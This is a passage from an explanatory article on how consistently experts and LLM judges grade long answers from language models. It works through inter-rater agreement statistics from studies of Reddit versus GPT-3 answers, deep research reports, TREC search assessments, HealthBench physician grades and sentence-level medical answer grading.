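With only 20 pairs of answers per field, these differences are easy to overinterpret. If experts choose each answer in a pair about equally often, two experts agree by chance half the time. A kappa of 0.50 then means they agree on 15 of the 20 pairs, and a kappa of 0.40 means they agree on 14, so physics and economics differ by a single pair.

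The higher agreement in history may reflect easy choices rather than clearer standards among historians. GPT-3's history answers were much shorter than the human ones, and the experts preferred the human answer about three-quarters of the time. Experts also agreed more when comparing two Reddit answers than when GPT-3 had written one of them, so agreement depends on the answers being compared as well as on the experts.

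### The reasons experts gave

Xu and colleagues analysed 50 explanations by the experts and 50 by crowdworkers, non-specialists who had compared answers for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers put more weight on conciseness and specific detail. In both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow, which is part of coherence.

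Experts are probably better at noticing false statements, but these counts may exaggerate the difference. The experts' explanations averaged about 175 words and the crowdworkers' 46, so the experts had more room to mention what they noticed. Their form also included direct questions about whether each answer contained errors or left part of the question unanswered. The two groups also judged answers to different questions.

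Xu and colleagues don't fault anyone for the disagreements between experts, since they had asked the experts for one overall verdict on each answer without saying how much each of its qualities should count. On a question about what toll roads are for, one economist rejected an answer because it covered only one use of tolls, while the other preferred it. The researchers conclude that a single overall score is not meaningful and that graders should assess qualities such as factuality and completeness separately.

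Their examples support this explanation for some of the disagreements, but experts can also make mistakes. One expert preferred GPT-3's account of why people go bald on top because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes. But the same expert wrote that 95% of cases are hereditary, so the environmental cause can explain few of them. Another expert who marked the answer down for including that cause would be disagreeing about fact rather than taste.

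Experts can also choose the same answer for different reasons. Two biologists chose the same explanation of how sperm come to carry an X or a Y chromosome, one because it gave a clearer example and the other because it was more detailed and flowed better.

### Ranking research reports

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied much longer answers. "Deep research" systems search the scientific literature and write reports with citations. The researchers wanted to know whether experts agreed with ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge gives each report four scores:

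- Answer recall is the share of required points that the report covers, so it measures comprehensiveness.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

The citation scores measure faithfulness to the sources. None of the four assesses coherence or checks facts independently of the citations, so the study can't show whether experts agree about factuality.

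The panel consisted of four computer scientists and a mathematician. For each of 200 computer science questions, two experts each read the same reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. This took each expert 45 to 50 minutes per question. Each set of three reports gives three pairs, so both experts' medals covered 600 pairwise comparisons in total. The comparisons are not independent, because an expert who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

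The two experts agreed on 55.0% of the comparisons. In the study of Reddit and GPT-3 answers, experts agreed on about 80%, but they had to choose a winner. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement with two equally common outcomes and 33% with three (A wins, B wins or a tie).

### What ties do to the figure

Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner. They report that giving half credit in such cases would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%.

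Giving half credit when only one expert declared a tie can't by itself raise agreement from 55% to 82.9%. The experts disagreed on 45% of comparisons, so even if every disagreement involved a tie, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. Full credit would give 82.9% if the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of comparisons. Leaving out the comparisons in which only one expert declared a tie would give the same figure if they chose opposite winners in about 11%. On either of these readings, most disagreements were between an expert who saw a winner and one who thought the reports were equally good, which is a much milder conflict than 55% agreement suggests.

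### What similar systems do to the figure

Hwang and colleagues also recalculated agreement for smaller groups of systems, using the experts' own final ranking to decide which were best and worst.

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between LLM judge and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| First, third and last | 64.1% | 71.4% |
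| First and last | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The experts agreed with each other far more often when one system was clearly better than the other. When they compared the best two systems, they agreed about as often as they did across all six, but the LLM judge's agreement with them fell to 43.4%.

In the last row, the judge agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other. A judge can do this without any skill at grading individual reports, so the result doesn't show that it grades better than the experts. Suppose each expert independently prefers the best system's report 84% of the time. Two experts would then agree on $0.84^2 + 0.16^2$, or 73%, of comparisons. A judge that always chose the best system, without reading the reports, would agree with each expert 84% of the time. If we ignore ties, these are almost exactly the observed figures.

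Hwang and colleagues' expert panel had 55% agreement, lower than the figures they list for three other benchmarks: 68% for OpenScholar, 68.4% for DeepResearch Bench and 84% for ResearchQA. Agreement depends partly on which systems are compared and how ties are treated, so the lower figure doesn't show that their panel was less careful. The other three benchmarks compared only three or four systems. On the same judgements, the panel's agreement rises to 73% when the comparison is limited to two very different systems, and to 82.9% when the researchers treat ties more leniently. Their table also lists DeepResearchGym, which reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 rather than a percentage of matches.

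A panel's agreement can look high or low depending on how it is measured. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers. At least two of the three agreed 92% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. Two out of three is an easy standard to meet, and on a yes-or-no question three people always meet it.

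### How experts weigh different qualities

In two smaller experiments, the experts rated relevance, coverage and citations separately before ranking the reports. This let Hwang and colleagues see which ratings best predicted each expert's preferences. The best predictors were relevance and coverage for an expert with the pseudonym FancyFox, and relevance and how well citations supported the claims for another, WoolyCat. The experts also gave different weight to qualities outside the benchmark, such as organisation and flow.

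Each expert in these experiments rated reports for at most ten questions, so the individual profiles are rough. But the experiments show why an overall preference is a poor test of a score for one quality. When experts chose questions close to their own expertise, the LLM judge's coverage score matched their overall preferences in only 25.0% of comparisons, but matched their direct ratings of coverage in 58.3%. The judge assessed coverage better than the first figure suggests, because the experts' overall preferences also depended on other things.

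### Grading answers to their own questions

An expert may not know what a complete answer to someone else's question should contain. Hwang and colleagues therefore compared existing questions with ones the experts wrote themselves. Four experts each picked five existing questions in or near their area, and all five wrote five questions each about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The table shows how often the LLM judge's scores agreed with the experts' ratings.

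| Quality | Questions experts picked | Questions experts wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four scores | 66.7% | 58.7% |

Agreement rose for relevance but fell for citation recall and for the average. The researchers suggest that experts who know the literature well have more specific expectations about the support a claim needs. They conclude that the LLM judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist.

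That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The columns come from 60 and 75 comparisons, so changes of 8 to 11 points could easily arise by chance. The questions and one of the six systems also differed between the two columns. Only one expert rated each set of reports, so the experiment measures agreement between expert and model and can't show whether specialists agree with each other more than generalists do.

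### Single answers and whole systems

Across the 600 comparisons, the LLM judge's overall score agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time, not far below the experts' 55.0% agreement with each other. On the comparisons where both experts agreed, the judge agreed with them 62.4% of the time. Replacing the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with other models made little difference.

The researchers also calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, using a version that adjusts for ties. Without that adjustment, tau is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Tau was 0.40 for the ranking of systems but 0.25 for single answers.

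Six systems is a small sample for this comparison, though. In the final rankings, the experts and the judge put 11 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order, and a random ranking would match at least that many 14% of the time. Three of the four mismatches involve Elicit, which the judge ranked second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, the correlation for systems rises to 0.70.

Systems should be easier to rank than single answers because averaging over many questions reduces the effect of differences between questions and graders. Suppose system A's answers are on average 0.3 points better than system B's on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap between their grades on a single question has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If these gaps follow a normal distribution, A gets the higher grade on a single question about 58% of the time, little better than chance. Over 100 independent questions,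 the standard deviation of the average gap falls to $1.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.15$ points, and A comes out ahead about 98% of the time, even though the individual grades are no more reliable.

Averaging a grader's scores over many answers removes only the errors that vary from answer to answer. Being equally harsh on every system doesn't change the ranking, but a grader who dislikes how one system formats its reports will rank that system too low, however many reports they read. Something similar may have happened with Elicit. Hwang and colleagues converted all the reports to the same format, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports look worse to the experts than its makers intended.

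### Evidence from search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied disagreement between judges for decades. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST organises, human assessors judge which documents are relevant to a query. The organisers then score each search system by how well it finds those documents. Assessors often disagree, so a system's score depends partly on whose judgements the organisers use.

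In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested whether disagreement between assessors changes the ranking of systems. For each query, two more assessors judged a sample of the documents that the original assessor had judged. With three assessors per query and $m$ queries, there are $3^m$ ways to choose one assessor for each query. Voorhees sampled from these combinations and ranked the systems using each sampled combination.

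*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* by Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) reports that assessors' judgements overlapped by only 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the rankings of systems had a tau of 0.89, which means that about 94% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order. NIST's summary slide *Consistency* gives an average tau of 0.938 and reports similar results for individual and group judgements. Rankings were also similar in a TREC competition for question-answering systems, where NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a tau of about 0.96 between rankings based on a single judge and rankings based on adjudicated judgements.

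Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern search systems, 43 short queries and a four-level relevance scale. Eight researchers took part, two for each query. Kappa between the original and new judgements was only 0.11 to 0.19, yet tau between the system rankings was still about 0.9. Some systems did change rank, especially those built on large language models. A high tau for the whole list therefore doesn't guarantee that any two leading systems are in the right order.

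The ranking is not always this stable. For a 2022 competition in searching foreign-language documents, *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) compared rankings based on two assessors' judgements. For some languages and scoring methods, tau was not far above 0.5, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems were ranked in the opposite order. The comparison used only 28 sets of judgements, so averaging did less to smooth out the disagreements.

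Judging whether a document is relevant is simpler than grading a long answer. More recent TREC competitions are closer to long-answer grading, because the systems write answers of up to 400 words. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how assessors measure the comprehensiveness of these answers. They list the facts that a good answer should contain, mark some as vital, and check which ones each answer includes. The researchers also had GPT-4o carry out the same steps and compared its results with the assessors'.

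Pradeep and colleagues found a tau of 0.887 between the human and automatic rankings of systems on one set of 36 questions. It was 0.826 when they used only 20 of those questions, as one would expect with less averaging. On another 20 questions, for which people wrote the lists of facts without a draft from GPT-4o, it was 0.727. Across single answers, tau was between 0.30 and 0.44, so Pradeep and colleagues call their method inadequate for diagnosing problems in individual answers.

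When GPT-4o only had to check answers against the list that the assessors had edited, tau for single answers rose from 0.328 to 0.599. Much of the disagreement about comprehensiveness therefore came from deciding what an answer should cover.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast between systems and single answers in the following year's results, including for whether citations support the text. The results also show that a ranking can be roughly right when the scores are not. The assessors judged that the top two systems' answers fully included 39% and 37% of the vital facts, while GPT-4.1, using the same lists of facts, judged that they included 48% and 50%. Either set of grades would help someone choose a good system, but GPT-4.1's grades make its answers look considerably more complete.

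These last two studies compare people with models, so they don't measure how much experts disagree with each other about long answers. The evidence that system rankings stay the same despite such disagreement comes mainly from judgements of documents.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When two experts, such as physicians grading a medical answer, give different grades, they may value different qualities, understand the question differently, or apply different standards, or one of them may have made a mistake. Any of these can produce the same pair of grades, so a panel study can measure disagreement without showing what caused it.

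Written explanations help, but people write them to defend a choice they have already made. Hwang and colleagues argue that experts often disagree because they have different ideas of quality, rather than because of random noise. But they did not have experts rank the same reports twice, so they can't rule out that much of the disagreement comes from each expert's own inconsistency.

The researchers showed experts 151 passages on whose relevance they had disagreed with the LLM judge, along with the judge's reasoning where available. The experts could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own only about 15% to 17% of the time. They switched more often on questions they had picked, and more often called the difference subjective on questions they had written. Some of the original verdicts were evidently not firm opinions, but experts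 who switched may have either noticed a mistake or deferred to a persuasive explanation. These were also disagreements with a model, and experts might have resolved disagreements with each other differently.

Parry and colleagues asked their graders to write down what they thought each searcher wanted. The notes revealed different causes for similarly low agreement on two queries. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", where Fleiss' kappa was 0.06, one grader imagined someone who wanted to know how a sibling's speech would be affected. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the terms and needed only the connection between the two conditions. A clearer query might have settled this disagreement. For a query about whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in the main part of Paris, kappa was 0.08, but both graders thought the searcher wanted a distance or travel time. They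 disagreed about whether a document that only placed the airport near Paris deserved any credit, and settling that required a clearer rubric.

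## Statistical analysis of physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

Experts' explanations can suggest why they disagreed about one answer, but not how common each cause is across thousands of answers. HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing language models, includes 60,896 judgements by physicians. This is enough for researchers to estimate how much of the variation in these judgements is associated with the physician, how much with the grading criterion, and how much with neither.

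### Grading one criterion at a time

The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public re-implementation, describes 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. OpenAI produced the simulated conversations through synthetic generation and by having people deliberately try to expose models' weaknesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

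Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In one example from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a response earns 7 points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. In another, a response loses 8 points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. An LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets. The score is the total points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible.

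About 39% of the criteria concern completeness (comprehensiveness), 33% accuracy (factuality) and 8% communication quality, which is close to coherence but also covers suitable vocabulary. The rest concern instruction following and context awareness, such as noticing that the user has left something out.

To check the LLM judge, OpenAI collected physicians' grades on 34 "consensus criteria", each of which applies to many conversations. The data contain 29,511 cases, each pairing one response to a conversation with one criterion. Each physician marks the criterion as "met" or "not met".

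Xu and colleagues attributed disagreement between experts partly to having to combine several qualities into one verdict. HealthBench's physicians judged one criterion at a time, and other physicians had already agreed that these criteria mattered. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians judging them still disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

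### How GPT-4.1 compared with the physicians

OpenAI measured the LLM judge's agreement with physicians using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" grades that the physicians also gave with the share of the physicians' "met" grades that the judge also gave.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also uses macro F1 because it is less sensitive than percent agreement to an imbalance between the two labels. In HealthBench, 77% of the physicians' grades are "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Its macro F1 would be only 0.44, because its F1 for "not met" would be zero.

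GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in OpenAI's check. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated it on a random sample of 3,000 cases, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 and the physicians scored 0.681 against each other. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) used the full data and a smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

An LLM judge can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other just by giving the verdict most of them favour, as in Hwang and colleagues' study. These scores therefore don't show that the models know more medicine than the physicians.

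Borgohain and Mariathas also quote OpenAI's range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians, and between physicians and the model. These may be F1 scores, because the range is closer to the macro F1 they report between physicians (0.57 to 0.73) than to the percentage of matching grades, which by their figures runs from about 70% to 81% depending on the type of conversation.

### Dividing up the variance

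Borgohain and Mariathas wanted to know where the differences between grades come from. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and modelled each grade as a sum of four parts:

$$\text{grade} = \text{overall mean} + \text{physician effect} + \text{criterion effect} + \text{remainder}$$

The overall mean was 0.758. If a physician marks "met" 5 percentage points more often than average, and responses meet a particular criterion 10 points less often than average, the model predicts a grade of 0.758 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.708. The remainder is then 1 − 0.708 = 0.292 if the physician marks the case "met" and 0 − 0.708 = −0.708 if the physician marks it "not met".

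The variance of each part shows how much it contributes to the differences between grades.

| Part | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |
| Total | 0.1807 | 100% |

The physicians' 2.4% still allows for some differences in severity. The square root of 0.0043 is about 0.066, so a fairly lenient physician might mark "met" 82% of the time and a fairly harsh one 69%. But this difference changes the verdict in only a minority of cases. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the share of split cases fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

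### Level, pattern and occasion noise

To interpret these shares, Borgohain and Mariathas use terms from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who call unwanted variation in judgements of the same case "system noise". Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, summarise its parts:

- Level noise is variation in different judges' average judgements. For graders, this means differences in severity.
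- Pattern noise is variation in how individual judges respond to particular cases. A doctor who once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer might send every farmer with chest pain for further tests, yet be no more cautious than other doctors with anyone else.
- Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing circumstances, such as a doctor running late at the end of a clinic.

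*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies these ideas to cancer treatment, gives the relationship between them:

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

The squares are variances, which is why they add up.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the physicians' 2.4% as level noise and the 81.8% remainder as pattern and occasion noise combined. They can't separate those two because no physician graded the same case twice. It is much easier to have a language model grade the same case again.

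Occasion noise could be large. Dlugos and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 test cases at different times. In 12 of the cases, at least 20% of the responses changed. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of their remainder, based on a study in which pathologists repeated their diagnosis of atypical breast tissue only 53% of the time. But reading tissue samples is a different task from grading a chatbot's answers, so this range is little more than a guess.

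### How much of the 81.8% is disagreement

Treating the whole remainder as noise overstates how much the physicians disagreed, because the model has no term for the case. Suppose two physicians grade ten responses on one criterion, and both mark the same five "met" and the other five "not met". The physicians are equally severe and there is only one criterion, so the model assigns all of the variance to the remainder. But the physicians agreed on every response, and the grades vary because five of the responses meet the criterion and five don't.

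Borgohain and Mariathas don't separate real differences between cases from disagreement about the same case, but their published figures are enough for a rough estimate:

1. If a share $p$ of physicians would mark a case "met", the variance of their grades for that case is $p(1-p)$.
2. Two physicians disagree if one marks "met" and the other "not met", which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. The variance within a case is therefore half the probability that two physicians disagree about it.
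3. The average disagreement between pairs of physicians was about 0.22, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11.
4. The total variance was 0.1807, and 0.11 / 0.1807 is about 61%.

By this estimate, roughly 60% of the variance comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case and 40% from differences between cases. Subtracting the 2.4% for severity from the 60% leaves disagreement accounting for about 58 of the remainder's 81.8 percentage points. The other 23 or so reflect differences between cases that physicians tend to agree on, such as one response being better than another.

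The split of the remainder into 58 and 23 points is less certain than the overall 60%. In a further test, Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for physicians who are unusually strict or lenient on particular criteria. This term accounted for half of the share previously attributed to the criterion and left the remainder at 81.8%. If that half also counts as disagreement between physicians, the remainder splits into about 51 and 31 points.

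For "met" and "not met" grades, the share of variance within cases is almost exactly 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, so the 61% estimate implies an alpha of about 0.39. The F1 scores provide a check, because kappa equals twice the macro F1, minus 1, for two interchangeable graders. The physicians' macro F1 of 0.672 on the full data gives a kappa of 0.34 and a within-case share of about 66%, somewhat higher than 61% but still well below 81.8%.

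Physicians in other studies have agreed more. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Two physicians graded the responses on criteria written for each conversation and reached a kappa of 0.51, so disagreement made up about half of the variance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded whether answers were correct and reached a mean alpha of 0.598, so disagreement made up about 40% of the variance. Physicians may find it easier to agree on correctness alone than on HealthBench's mixture of qualities, but differences in the questions, answers or graders could also explain the gap.

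### What two graders can and can't show

In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. Two grades per case are enough to estimate the average disagreement across thousands of cases, but they give little information about the correctness distribution for any single case. If 80% of physicians would mark a case "met", two graders would both mark it "met" 64% of the time, split 32% of the time, and both mark it "not met" 4% of the time. Two graders can therefore agree on a contested case. They can also split on a case that is hardly contested. If 95% of physicians would mark a case "met", two graders would still split almost 10% of the time.

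Using a pooled label doesn't solve this problem. Inspect Evals compares LLM judges with the majority of physicians, but there is no majority when two physicians disagree.

Having so few graders also makes disagreement harder to explain. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance in the grades, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. The share of disagreement explained would be low even if researchers knew a lot about each case. For example, if every case had the same 22% chance of a split, which cases split would depend only on which two physicians graded them, and no feature of the cases could explain the difference.

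### Factors that explained little

Borgohain and Mariathas used a language model to assign each conversation to a medical specialty. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of cases in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology. Disagreement varied somewhat across specialties overall, but none of the 300 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

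Physicians also disagreed about as often when they graded within their own specialty. This was a weak test, because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

HealthBench's own labels, which describe the type of conversation and the quality that a criterion concerns, didn't help explain the remaining variance either. Adding them to the model lowered the criterion's share from 15.8% to 10.5% but changed the residual variance by only 0.12%. I would expect this if the labels mostly describe the criterion, since the model already had a term for it.

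Labels such as accuracy, completeness and communication quality therefore don't explain the remainder. But the published disagreement rates are grouped by type of conversation, from 19.2% for conversations about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for those where the model must seek more context, so they can't show whether physicians agree more on factuality than on comprehensiveness or coherence.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues provide some evidence on how much clinicians agree about separate qualities of an answer. When clinicians compared pairs of answers to difficult patient cases, kappa between them was 0.51 for clinical soundness, 0.45 for clarity and completeness together, and 0.31 for safety. These figures include only pairs for which all the clinicians agreed on the overall winner or agreed that the answers tied, so agreement on a typical pair may be lower.

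The wording of the criteria had a small effect on disagreement. Physicians disagreed more about criteria that called for a value judgement than about those that called for a factual or procedural check. Wording and length together explained only about 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. Only an experiment that rewrites the criteria could show whether clearer ones would reduce disagreement.

Some of HealthBench's other criteria are more obviously faulty because they contradict each other. Hisada and colleagues found one conversation in which stopping a medication earned 7 points under one criterion and lost 10 under another. Such contradictions can distort a model's score even if every physician agrees on which criteria the model met.

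Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases would split the physicians. They measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen split case above a randomly chosen unanimous one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. A model using simple features such as word counts did so 58% of the time. Models using numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance.

### Why disagreement peaks at middling quality

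Physicians agreed most about responses that were clearly good or clearly bad. Borgohain and Mariathas used the average share of "met" grades as a measure of quality. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where this share was above 94%, and on 38.5% where it was below half. The fitted curve shows disagreement rising from low quality to a peak in the middle, then falling.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If a share $p$ of physicians would mark a case "met", the probability that two physicians disagree is $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% when $p$ is 50%, 18% when $p$ is 90%, and 2% when $p$ is 99%. The same grades also determine both measured quality and disagreement, so if every grade is "met", quality is at its maximum and disagreement is zero.

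Borgohain and Mariathas reduced this overlap by recalculating quality with a leave-one-out method. By an approximate measure, quality then explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%. The smaller figure is still statistically significant, but they warn that it may still reflect some overlap, because related cases from the same conversation contribute to the recalculated quality scores.

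### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The most useful result concerns uncertainty in the question itself. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty is reducible if more information could remove it, for example when the user omits relevant details or phrases the question ambiguously, and irreducible if medicine has no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases with these tags.

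| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of disagreement were 0.28 / 0.72, or about 0.39, with reducible uncertainty, and 0.132 / 0.868, or about 0.15, with none. The odds were therefore about 2.55 times as high with reducible uncertainty, although the disagreement rate was only about twice as high.

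Suppose a parent asks whether to call a doctor after a child bumps their head, but doesn't mention the child's age or symptoms. One physician might picture a toddler who keeps vomiting and another a teenager with a small bruise, so they could reasonably disagree about whether a reassuring response is adequate. But when medical evidence is inconclusive, physicians can agree that a good response should say so. The 95% confidence interval for irreducible uncertainty runs from 0.82 to 1.25, which doesn't rule out a modest effect.

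A second set of tags supports the same conclusion. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the conversation lacked sufficient context and 25.8% where it had enough.

Borgohain and Mariathas note that the uncertainty tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but the practical effect might be larger than that suggests. Physicians disagreed in about 19% of the 8,526 cases. If supplying the missing information lowered the disagreement rate in cases with reducible uncertainty to the 13.2% seen in cases without uncertainty, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, eliminating nearly a third of the disagreements.

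That calculation assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement, which the study doesn't establish. It compared different conversations, and physicians may also have applied different criteria to them. A stronger test would have physicians grade the same response on the same criterion, once with the missing details included in the question and once without them.

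## Experiments that change the grading instructions

Having graders mark the same answers under different instructions can show more directly what affects agreement. *LONGQAEVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), also known as CQA-Eval, did this with medical answers, comparing grades for whole answers with grades for single sentences.

### Whole answers and single sentences

The researchers took 100 patient questions from an online health service, each with a physician's answer, and added answers from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians graded the 300 answers in two groups of three, so each answer had three graders. They graded the same answers both as a whole and by sentence, alternating between batches of each kind. In the sentence batches, they graded up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer, seeing each one highlighted within the whole answer.

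The physicians used a five-level scale from "disagree" to "agree" to rate three qualities:

- Correctness is whether the answer fits current medical knowledge, which is close to factuality.
- Relevance is whether it addresses the patient's question. The instructions asked whether it dealt with every concern the patient raised, so relevance includes some comprehensiveness.
- Risk disclosure is whether it communicates risks and reasons to avoid a treatment.

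Before calculating agreement, the researchers merged the five levels into three. They compared the sentence grades directly and also combined each physician's sentence grades into a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. One incorrect sentence was enough to make the answer incorrect, but one relevant sentence was enough to make it relevant, and one sentence about risks was enough to count as risk disclosure.

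| Kappa between physicians | Whole answers | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Risk disclosure | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that grading each sentence separately suits correctness because a grader can check a factual statement against medical knowledge, while relevance depends on several sentences together. For risk disclosure, graders have to decide what the answer should have said, and they can't highlight a warning that is missing.

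This is plausible and fits the TREC evidence that much of the disagreement about comprehensiveness comes from deciding what an answer should cover. But two sentences that are each reasonable alone can also create a factual error together. For example, one might give a dose of two tablets every four hours and the other a daily limit of eight. A patient who followed the first around the clock would take twelve.

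### Testing the comparison

The kappa in the table is Randolph's kappa, which assumes that graders who guess would choose every level equally often. With $k$ levels,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement. This assumption can raise the result considerably. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, physicians' grades matched 84.1% of the time. That gives 0.68 if chance agreement is one half, but Cohen's kappa, which uses the physicians' actual grade frequencies, was 0.61.

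The kappa formula implies that physicians agreed on correctness for about 83% of whole answers, 93% of single sentences and 94% of combined verdicts. For relevance, they agreed on about 81%, 55% and 65%. Combining the sentence ratings therefore raised the percentage of agreement on relevance. Kappa still fell from 0.32 to 0.29 because the combined verdicts have two levels instead of three, which makes chance agreement higher.

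Agreement also depends on the rule for combining sentence ratings into a verdict on the whole answer. Suppose one physician marks one of six sentences as false and another marks none. They agree on five of the six sentences but give opposite verdicts on the answer. If each marks a different sentence as false, they agree on only four sentences, but their verdicts match. The low agreement on relevance is puzzling under this rule, since almost any reply to a patient's question should contain at least one relevant sentence.

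A bigger problem is that the physicians found very little wrong when they graded sentences. Average correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the answers by physicians. If these scores are roughly the share of "correct" verdicts, two people who marked 97% of answers correct without reading them would agree 94% of the time, for a Randolph's kappa of 0.87. The same calculation applies to the other scores.

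| | Average score | Kappa expected without reading | Kappa reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, whole answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Correctness, sentences combined | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Relevance, whole answers | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Relevance, sentences combined | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

These estimates are rough because the published averages may include some neutral grades. But differences in how often physicians gave the most common grade could explain nearly all of the rise for correctness and the fall for relevance. The physicians matched more often on correctness when they graded sentences, but testing whether sentence grading helps them agree on which answers contain errors would require answers with more errors.

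Sentence grading also seems to have made the physicians less consistent with themselves. At the end of the study, each physician regraded six answers they had graded at the beginning. They repeated their correctness grade 97% of the time for whole answers but 86% for sentences. Consistency on relevance also fell, from 86% to 64%, but consistency on risk disclosure rose from 47% to 67%. Bologna and colleagues consider six answers per physician too few for firm conclusions.

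When physicians graded whole answers for risk disclosure on three levels, two physicians agreed about 49% of the time (a kappa of 0.24), and a physician matched their own earlier grade 47% of the time. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from unstable judgements rather than lasting differences of opinion.

The instructions changed the scores as well as the agreement between graders. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when graded as a whole, below those of GPT-4 (0.92) and Llama (0.93), but came first when graded by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders of whole answers gave the models credit for longer, more elaborate replies. Another possibility is that the graders counted missing information as incorrect, which is hard to do when grading a single sentence. The whole-answer score for correctness would then partly measure comprehensiveness.

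### The cost of sentence grading

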